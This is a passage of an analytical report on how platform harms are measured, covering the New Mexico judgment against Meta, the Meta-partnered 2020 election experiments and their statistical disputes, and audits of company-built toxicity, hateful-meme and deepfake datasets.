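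The judge told jurors to base the number of violations on how many people under 18 had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. MLex reported that the jury found 37,500 violations on each of two counts and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18. The jury's count was about 18 percent of that estimate, so it did not accept that better information would have mattered to all of them. Meta said that it disagreed with the verdict and that it is clear about how hard harmful content is to find and remove.

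A second trial, without a jury, considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In a judgment on August 6, 2026, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that it had. He also found that Meta's enforcement reports were "insufficient to disclose" the risks to young users or to correct what Meta had misrepresented elsewhere. The reports were also hard to find, because Meta's home page did not link directly to the section of the website that contained them, app users had to go through several menus, and new users did not see them when they signed up.

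The judge relied on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert for the state, for the third paragraph. Lubin testified that the reports were "assessing Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems" and not how common the problems were. This is correct for the proactive rate but only partly correct for prevalence, which Meta estimates from a random sample of all views, including views of posts that its detection software missed. Lubin also concluded that teenagers cannot learn from the reports how often people like them encounter suicide content, eating disorder content or sexual exploitation. That broader conclusion still follows, because the reports use Meta's own definitions, give no separate figures for teenagers and count views instead of people.

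The judge found that the prevalence figures did not work as a risk warning, but did not find that they were false or that Meta had designed them to mislead. Meta could fairly reply that it never designed them as a warning, since they measure how well it enforces its own rules. But that defence fails if a company also uses the figures to reassure the public about safety.

### What the court ordered about measurement

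The judgment requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to change how its platforms work for young people in New Mexico. A few of the orders concern information and measurement, but none changes how Meta calculates prevalence.

Meta must show a banner on Facebook and Instagram that links to its safety information and to the section of its website with its enforcement reports. Users under 18 must see the banner at least once a week and adults at least once a month, and the state can edit it. This addresses the complaint that the reports were hard to find, but users who follow the link will find the same figures that the judge considered inadequate.

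The order on research access goes further. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 and now offers approved researchers a database called the Meta Content Library. The judgment requires Meta to keep the library open, and university oversight boards will decide which researchers, methods and projects qualify. Meta would lose one of its main means of influencing outside research, because it could no longer reject a study whose question it disliked. But the library contains only public posts, so researchers cannot use it to see what a particular teenager saw or received in private messages.

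One order does set a numerical target. Within 30 days Meta had to report its current rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material, and by the end of five years the rate must be at least 5 percent better. The order does not define the rate. The share of all such material that Meta detects can't be measured directly, because nobody has a full count of the images its software missed. If Meta instead reported a proactive rate, the figure could improve even if detection did not. The 5 percent target is also ambiguous, since an improvement from 60 percent could mean reaching 63 percent or 65 percent.

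Meta also supplies its own starting rate, and a low one would make the target easier to reach, just as poor early results on the new emissions test would have helped European carmakers meet theirs. There is no evidence that Meta has understated its rate, but a regulator could prevent it from doing so by defining the rate and testing the software on images that Meta had not seen.

The judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor, and explained why using a comparison Meta had made during the trial between itself and a polluting factory. A monitor would normally measure the pollution and report whether it was within acceptable levels, the judge reasoned, but the state wanted this one to decide which pollutants to test for and what level was acceptable. The judge called the proposal vague and said the court might appoint a monitor later if a particular requirement caused repeated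 disputes. The criticism is fair, but the refusal leaves the measuring to Meta, which must report on its own compliance every six months. European law, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to undergo outside audits.

Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. New Mexico's attorney general told News From The States that the appeal could take "months, if not years". The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

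## Misinformation experiments run with the platforms

Researchers can test whether misinformation changes what people believe by altering the feeds of some randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. Counting how often people see misinformation isn't enough, because people who follow unreliable sources may already have agreed with them. These experiments usually require the platform's help. The largest such collaboration is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which Meta worked with academics from Stanford, Princeton, New York University and elsewhere. Its results were mostly favorable to Meta, and researchers still disagree about how much Meta's involvement contributed to that.

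### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Meta paid for the study. The academics took no money for it, but nine of those who signed one of its papers, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), had other ties to Meta, such as grants, consulting fees or shares. Under the terms set out in the paper, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

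Meta kept the data on individual users. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor and the project's independent observer, described the arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also turned down early proposals to test whether new features would reduce polarisation. The experiments could therefore show what happened when Meta removed an existing feature, but not whether a different design would do less harm.

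The team preregistered its experiments, so nobody could pick a convenient outcome afterward and present it as the one they had meant to test. But one paper disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who worry that each was a chance to hide an unwelcome result. Disclosing them at least lets readers judge whether they mattered.

### What the experiments changed

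The best-known experiment replaced the algorithm that ranks posts with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Another experiment reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Other teams removed reshared posts (covered in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*) or political advertisements (*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

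| Change | Participants | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | None measurable |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | None measurable |
| A third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | None measurable |
| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | None detectable |
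| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks | None that met the study's threshold |

For the deactivation experiment, Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users. About 53,000 agreed to give up Facebook for a payment, and 19,857 of them qualified for the main analysis. The researchers paid 27 percent of this group $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election. They paid the others $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving. The Instagram experiment worked the same way.

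People who left Facebook knew less about recent news. They also participated less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving did not significantly affect whether they voted or thought the election was legitimate.

### Emergency measures in the comparison group

In the chronological-feed experiment, the comparison group kept Facebook's algorithmic feed. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of what this group saw than of what the chronological group saw, which suggests that the algorithm protects people from misinformation. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm was not in its usual state, because Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, intended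 to make false claims of voter fraud and other unreliable news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not mention these measures in their paper.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of news link views. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, so the share was lower for a little over half of it.

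As a rough estimate, suppose untrustworthy sources account for 100 of every 10,000 views in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed would then have about 59, or 41 percent fewer. If the emergency measures cut that number by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent. If the measures worked only from election day, the number would have been about 68 and the gap 32 percent. Both estimates assume that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. If they reduced misinformation there too, the correction is smaller.

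On these figures, the algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, but the difference was only about half to three-quarters as large as reported. The 24 percent is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing periods before and after the election, when the supply of misinformation was changing too, and because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original paper.

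*Science*, which had published the experiment, printed the criticism along with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* (2024), they stand by their results and say they had always warned that the findings were more complicated than Meta suggested. They did write in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That general caution was fair, but a reader could not have guessed from it that Meta had changed the system halfway through.

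Meta told the journal's editor that it had been open about the measures. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told him that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The academics could therefore have known about the measures and asked what effect they had.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison accurately describes the effect on the measurement, but it also suggests that Meta acted to influence the results, and there is no evidence of that. Meta had an obvious reason to restrain misinformation after a disputed election, whether or not anyone was studying the platform. Bagchi and colleagues say only that a platform could change its algorithm to look better during a study, and that outsiders would have trouble noticing.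 The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 measures began or what each one did.

Researchers also disagree about who controlled the definitions. Other academics had written that such collaborations gave companies control over how to code the variables. Two members of the project, González-Bailón and Lazer, rejected this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), though they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics replied in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the project's academics relied on the platform's own classifiers and categories, and that this makes the findings hard to replicate. Both sides are partly right, because the academics decided how to analyse the variables, but the deactivation experiment counted a story as false if Meta's fact-checking partners had rated it false.

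### The independent observer's verdict

Wagner attended about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing and interviewed 41 people. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future collaborations, because it had "independence by permission".

One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have had network data, because another team in the project was using a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether there had been a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

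Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. The first results, in July 2023, produced headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, so the order benefited Meta without anyone having to hide a result. There was a good practical reason to start with the experiments, which needed less work to combine different sources of data. The project could instead have started with its broad description of what people saw on Facebook, though Wagner says that was a much larger job.

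Meta then claimed more than the papers did. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". Affective polarisation is the difference between how people feel about their own party's supporters and the other side's. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Hardly anyone had claimed that social media alone causes polarisation, so evidence against that claim does little to show that Facebook doesn't contribute to it.

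### The dispute over statistical thresholds

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accuse Meta's researchers of demanding stronger evidence for harms than for benefits. Their main example is the effect of leaving Facebook on votes for Donald Trump, which they describe as a 2.6 percent reduction. To measure this effect, Allcott and colleagues scored participants +1 if they reported voting for Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026. That would happen if 13 of every 1,000 participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 26 of every 1,000 stayed home instead of voting for Trump.

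The result had a p-value of 0.015. If leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15 times in 1,000. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. But Allcott and colleagues tested 16 main results, eight on each platform. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 21 percent chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.015 or lower.

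The researchers therefore converted the p-values into q-values, which limit the expected share of false alarms among the results they accept. With a refined version of the method, the vote result had a q-value of 0.076, above the preregistered threshold of 0.05. Anyone who accepts all results with q-values up to 0.076 should expect no more than about 7.6 percent of them to be false alarms. The simplest version of the method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. The vote result's p-value of 0.015 ranked third among 16 tests, so this version gives 0.015 × 16 ÷ 3, or 0.08.

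The correction also changed the conclusions about two results that Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not mention. Most effects in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.57 standard deviations higher than other participants at telling true stories from false ones.

| Effect of leaving Facebook | Size | p-value | q-value |
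|---|---|---|---|
| Less political participation | 0.167 standard deviations | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Less knowledge of recent news | 0.098 standard deviations | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Lower Trump vote score | 0.026 points | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| Better at telling true stories from false ones | 0.042 standard deviations | 0.012 | 0.132 |
| Less affective polarisation | 0.031 standard deviations | 0.049 | 0.189 |

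The first two effects, which remained statistically significant after the correction, reflect well on Facebook because they suggest that using it keeps people informed and involved. The other three reflect badly on it, and were significant at the usual threshold only without the correction.

Even so, the correction was probably right. The researchers chose it before they had the data and applied it to good and bad results alike. The academics had the final say on the plan. Correcting for only the eight Facebook tests would give the vote result a q-value of about 0.06, which is still not significant. The vote result also fits poorly with the others. Participants' opinions of Trump barely changed, and from that change the authors would have expected the vote score to fall by only about 0.008.

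The looser standard comes from a 2010 paper on Facebook use and well-being, in which company researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. The paper appeared a decade before the election study, and the academics who led that study did not write it. A double standard would be easier to show if the same team had applied different rules to benefits and harms at the same time.

The critics have a stronger case when they question whether 0.05 is the right threshold for a possible harm. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and someone worried about elections might reasonably prefer to risk a false alarm. The vote result would meet the 2010 paper's standard even after correction. Allcott and colleagues reported in their abstract that leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, and wrote that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. "Not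 significant" here means that the evidence fell short of a threshold, which both Meta's critics and its defenders can easily mistake for evidence of no effect.

### Crowd-written notes and the choice of endpoint

In a 2022 study of Birdwatch, the system of corrective notes now called Community Notes, Twitter's researchers counted only the engagement that a post lost after its note appeared. The dispute over the study is about this choice of measure.

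Later research shows how much the choice matters. In 2025, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford estimated that notes on X (formerly Twitter) cut reposts by about 46 percent after the notes appeared, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole life. Both figures cover only posts that received a note, and many misleading posts never get one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of the system's wider introduction on X, which found that delays made the notes much less effective.

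The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding whether notes can replace professional fact-checkers. Meta replaced fact-checkers with notes in the United States in 2025, and its own Oversight Board judged in March 2026 that notes were not an adequate substitute.

### Removing untrustworthy sources from the feed

In July 2026 the election project published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that tested misinformation more directly. For three months around the election, the researchers removed most posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 consenting users. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, while foundations supported the academics, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). The lead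 academics again had final control over the text.

The researchers first measured exposure to untrustworthy sources among all active adult users in the United States. These sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1 percent on Instagram. Like the prevalence figures that Meta publishes, the median doesn't show how unevenly the content is spread. About 23 percent of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received 80 percent of it. For the most exposed 2.5 percent of users, these sources made up at least 14 percent of what they saw on Facebook.

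The experiment cut exposure in the feed by about 70 percent. Total exposure fell by only about 54 percent on each platform, presumably because people also came across these sources outside the feed. On Facebook, participants saw an average of 2.6 such posts a day instead of 5.6, and on Instagram 10.6 instead of 22.9. The researchers compared ten preregistered outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media. None changed measurably, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

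Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. Meta's emergency measures also applied to the comparison group, so the experiment tested the effect of removing more untrustworthy posts from feeds that already had fewer than usual.

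Rizoiu's most important objection is that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta had given it at least two strikes for misinformation, based on its fact-checking partners' ratings. Those partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020, although Meta's software then applied such verdicts to many similar posts. Everything they missed counted as trustworthy. For COVID-19 vaccines, the only subject on which researchers have compared the two, unflagged misleading content had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers caught.

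If most of the influential misinformation stayed in both groups' feeds, removing the rest would do little even if misinformation strongly affects beliefs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Meta's strike system than about misinformation in general. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues rightly conclude only that a feasible change to the platform reduced exposure but is unlikely to affect beliefs immediately. They also say that their results offer limited guidance on what happens when a platform stops fact-checking altogether. Nobody can repeat the experiment on Meta's platforms in the United States, because the strike system ended when Meta dropped its fact-checkers there.

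### Harm that builds up over years or across a society

Allcott and colleagues ruled out an effect on issue polarisation (how far apart the parties' supporters are on policy) larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Thousands of participants in these experiments barely changed, which is evidence against the beliefs that a few weeks on Facebook transforms an ordinary user's politics or that a few weeks away will undo the damage.

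Slow harm is much harder to detect. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Facebook did not exist for most of that period, but suppose it caused all of the current annual rise. The two groups in the deactivation experiment differed for five weeks, and the rise over that time would be about 0.002 standard deviations. The margin of error on the experiment's estimate was about 0.031, or 15 times as large. To detect an effect that small, the researchers would have needed more than 200 times as many participants, or over four million people.

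Even that assumes that five weeks away reverses five weeks of use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that attitudes formed over years would disappear so quickly. An experiment on X, which researchers ran without the company, gives their doubt some support. The feed algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had found nothing because switching an algorithm off does not undo the effects it has already had. But X's feed may have a political effect that Facebook's did not have in 2020.

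An experiment's timing can also affect its results. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott and Gentzkow ran a smaller deactivation experiment without Meta and found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations. They suggest the 2020 experiment did not repeat this result because political news was everywhere during a presidential campaign, or because it asked about different issues. Wagner also thinks an election is the least likely time to find a fall in polarisation. He would have preferred to start nearly two years earlier, with some people taking part at the beginning and others closer to the vote.

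A short experiment can find an effect. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) gave people a mobile app that hid politicians' posts from their X feeds, and found that this made them less susceptible to misinformation. The study also shows that outside researchers can sometimes change a feed without the platform's cooperation.

Experiments that change the feeds of scattered individuals can't measure a platform's effect on a whole society. If Facebook rewards politicians for being more extreme, or leads newspapers to chase angry readers, people who leave it still live with the same politicians and newspapers as people who stay. The effect is the same in both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken a participant who gives up social media to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note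 that the effects could be quite different if many people left Facebook at once.

To study effects on that scale, researchers have to compare whole communities, such as places that gained access to a platform at different times. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that studies without controlled experiments consistently find evidence of harm, and that journals undervalue these studies. Such studies can follow changes over years, but they are more open to the objection that the places differed in other ways. Meta's experiments avoid that objection, which is a good reason to trust them about individuals over a few weeks, but not to prefer them on questions about whole communities or longer periods, which they cannot address.

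## Audits of company-built toxicity, hateful-meme and deepfake datasets

In the election experiments, Meta kept the data on individual users, so outsiders could not rerun the analysis. But Google and Facebook have given researchers free tools and datasets for detecting harmful content, which outsiders can test directly. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, and Facebook's collections of hateful memes and deepfake videos became standards. They date from 2017 to 2020, so the early results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They still show how researchers can adopt a company's definition of harm even if the company never paid them.

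The three datasets measure how well software detects harmful content, or how much of it a language model writes. They don't measure how much harm a platform does, as prevalence tries to. A low detection score did not make Facebook look dangerous, so any influence the company had is more likely to appear in what it counted as harmful and which cases it included.

### From crowd ratings to a toxicity score

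Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that other software could query. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw trained a model on people's ratings of comments from Wikipedia and news sites to predict how people would rate a new comment. The model gives any short text a score between 0 and 1.

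Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. That suits a newspaper that wants civil comments, but abuse can also hold people's attention. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, reports that in one experiment, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on the feeds. Taken literally, Jigsaw's definition leaves out abuse that keeps people on a platform. This omission probably had little effect on the scores, because the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of the definition.

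The score is also easy to misread as the probability that a comment is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance in that dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. On a site with 2 toxic comments for every 98 others, the odds would be 14 to 294, or a chance of about 5 percent, assuming that toxic comments score alike in both places. A count of comments above some threshold is therefore a poor estimate of how much abuse a site contains.

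### How the score became a yardstick for language models

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to measure how often language models write toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and asked the models to continue from the first half. A continuation counted as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. When GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, continued each harmless opening 25 times, it wrote something toxic at least once for half of them.

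The researchers needed an automatic grader because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score. They found 88 percent agreement between Google's Perspective and their own judgments on 100 web documents, but only 80 percent on 100 texts written by a language model. Their paper lists funding from US government agencies and none from Google. They seem to have chosen Perspective because it was convenient and widely used, much as heart researchers without company funding adopted the quick test that drug companies preferred.

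Stanford's HELM, a public comparison of language models, adopted RealToxicityPrompts. In *GLaM* (2021), Google used the same prompts and its own Perspective toxicity scores to grade one of its language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. Using the same tool for filtering and testing hides its mistakes. If Perspective misses a veiled insult, the filter leaves it in the training data, and the test misses it again when the model repeats it.

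This gave Google no exclusive advantage, since any developer could filter its data with Perspective for free. Cohere, which has described a similar filter, had the models with the lowest toxicity scores in HELM. Those models may have been less toxic, or they may only have produced text that Perspective scores as less toxic, and it's impossible to tell which from the ranking.

### Dialect bias

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that people who labelled several widely used datasets were more likely to rate text as toxic if it had features of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive if they were in the dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested models trained on five sets of tweets and found the same kind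 of bias in all five.

Perspective has this problem too. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested it and several other tools on tweets, YouTube data and spoken interviews, and found bias in most of the tools. In their example, a text ending "The police murder us" got a higher toxicity score than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully." *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that when another team scored tweets by prominent American drag queens, many of their accounts were rated more toxic than those of white nationalists. Perspective scores only the words, so it cannot tell a joke between friends from an attack.

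Academic datasets have the same dialect bias, so Google's interests are a poor explanation for it. A likelier cause is that raters judged short texts without knowing who wrote them. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap et al. told them it was in African American English. The choice of raters also matters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

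Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders can measure Perspective's bias but cannot trace its source. However, Jigsaw's own researchers found and published that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce this kind of error.

Perspective covers 18 languages, but its scores are not comparable between them. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that it rates German text as more toxic than similar text in other languages. In another test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A researcher who applied one threshold to both languages would miss abuse in Hindi that the tool catches in English.

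### Scores that changed without notice

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran the RealToxicityPrompts text through Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of about 46 percent, though the paper gives it as 49. The text was the same, but Jigsaw had retrained Perspective. When the researchers rescored the existing outputs of the 37 models in HELM, 24 models changed places in the main toxicity ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

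Changes like these can create an appearance of progress. One technique for making models less toxic was published with an average worst-case toxicity score of 33.2 percent. A few months later, the same outputs scored 23.6 percent. A developer that compared its new model with old published figures could therefore report an improvement even if the model was no better. Any AI developer, including Google, would benefit from appearing to improve in this way.

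Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since slang changes and the tool had known biases to fix, but it should have numbered each version and announced every update. Pozzobon and colleagues also had a conflict of interest because they worked at Cohere, but Cohere's models led the ranking both before and after the rescoring.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After that, nobody will be able to score new texts with it or repeat old results. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the scores of 5.9 million texts as a partial record.

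Newer options include OpenAI's free moderation service and downloadable models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. OpenAI's service uses fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model without changing the model's name, so researchers could face the same problem again. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers write their own definition of harm, but results are comparable only if researchers publish the exact wording.

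### Hateful memes built from stock photographs

Facebook released the Hateful Memes Challenge in 2020 to test whether software could understand a picture and its caption together. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is pleasant over a picture of roses and insulting over a picture of a skunk.

The researchers began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Annotators removed memes that were not in English or that contained nudity, calls to violence or slurs. They then rebuilt each remaining meme by putting its text over a similar stock photograph from Getty Images, because Facebook could not get permission from the unknown people who had made the originals. The final dataset had 10,000 memes, which took an average of 27 minutes each to annotate.

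For hateful memes, annotators also tried to make "benign confounders", harmless near-copies with a different picture or caption. A program that reacts to a single word would give the same answer for a hateful meme and a harmless copy with the same caption, so it would get one of them wrong. Facebook's best early model was right 69.5 percent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 percent, while trained annotators scored 84.7 percent.

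The confounders did not remove every shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) points out that most of the hateful memes became harmless when the caption simply described the picture. The winner of a contest with 3,173 participants exploited a statistical quirk in how Facebook had built the dataset. *Feels Bad Man* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on the memes also tended to flag words such as "Jew" in harmless contexts.

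Facebook's definition of hate covered attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability, and closely resembled its own content rules. It did not count attacks on individuals for other reasons, or attacks on groups that commit hate. The researchers decided against a separate category for offensive memes, partly because adding one would make the results harder to act on. This makes sense for a moderator who has to keep or remove a post, but anyone who uses the dataset to study harm will not be counting cruelty about someone's weight or clothes.

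### Testing the models on memes from Pinterest

In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took models trained on Facebook's memes and tested them on memes from Pinterest. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1. Facebook supplied each caption as typed text, but software had to read the Pinterest captions from the images, so the researchers also tested the models on Facebook's memes with captions read by software.

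| Model | Facebook, typed captions | Facebook, captions read by software | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (picture and text) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| MMBT-Grid (picture and text) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Concat BERT (picture and text) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| CLIP with extra training (picture only) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The first four models did worse on memes from Pinterest than on Facebook's memes with typed captions. For two of them, misread captions could explain the whole drop. CLIP, which was pretrained on about 400 million images and captions from the internet, did slightly better on the Pinterest memes.

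These results are weaker evidence than they look. In both samples 37 percent of the memes were hateful, so a program that flagged every meme would get an F1 score of 0.54. The first four models scored below that even on Facebook's memes. The Pinterest labels were also rough, because the researchers classified memes by the search term that found them, such as "sexist memes". A safer criticism is that Facebook's dataset made the task easier than real moderation. It supplied the captions and consisted almost entirely of pictures with text on top, while about 23 percent of the Pinterest memes were screenshots or plain text.

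General-purpose models that handle both images and text can now detect hateful memes, but researchers still use Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset to test them. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), for example, used it to test an OpenAI model five years after Facebook wrote the dataset's definition of hate.

### Deepfakes made with paid actors

In 2019 Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit. The prizes totalled $1 million, and Engadget put the full cost to Facebook at around $10 million. Facebook hired 3,426 actors who agreed to have their faces altered, and used 960 of them in the final dataset of 128,154 clips. Many earlier datasets used videos of people who had not agreed to this.

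The Deepfake Detection Challenge drew 2,114 teams. The best model on the public test was right 82.56 percent of the time. On 10,000 videos that the teams had never seen, the winner was right 65.18 percent of the time, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Half of the videos in both tests were fake, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

The unseen videos were half new clips of actors and half videos from the internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports results for each half using log loss, an error score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a program that gave every video a 50 percent chance of being fake would score 0.69. The winner scored 0.20 on the actors and 0.66 on the internet videos, while the third-placed team's 0.70 on the internet videos was worse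 than guessing. Still, given one real and one fake video from the internet, the best models would rate the fake as more suspicious about 73 percent of the time.

Facebook released only the half of this test set made with actors, so later researchers have tested their detectors on the kind of video the winners found easy. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2024) uses 5,000 of the contest's test videos and describes the dataset as widely considered the most challenging. Leaving out the other half makes deepfake detection look easier than it was, though Facebook probably had no right to redistribute those internet videos, and Dolhansky and colleagues criticise other datasets for unclear rights.

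The 65 percent figure also came from a test in which half the videos were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that fewer than one real-world video in a million may be a deepfake. At one in a million, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of genuine videos would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every fake it found.

The contest defined a deepfake as a video in which a neural network had swapped someone's face, which excluded misleading videos made with ordinary editing software. Some clips had altered voices, but the contest did not count these as deepfakes. The clips showed actors talking in everyday settings, so they did not represent sexual deepfakes, one of the technology's most harmful uses. The test also could not separate harmful fakes from harmless ones such as parodies.

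Later datasets have filled some of these gaps. WildDeepfake contains 7,314 face sequences from internet videos, and a 2024 contest covered still images and videos with sound. *Inclusion 2024 Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* reports that the contest's best entries still missed too many fakes when they had to keep false alarms low.

### What the companies left out

Most of the omissions have practical explanations, although some could also have benefited the companies.

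| Left out | Practical reason | Possible benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Releasing them would invade users' privacy | Harassment in messages gets less attention |
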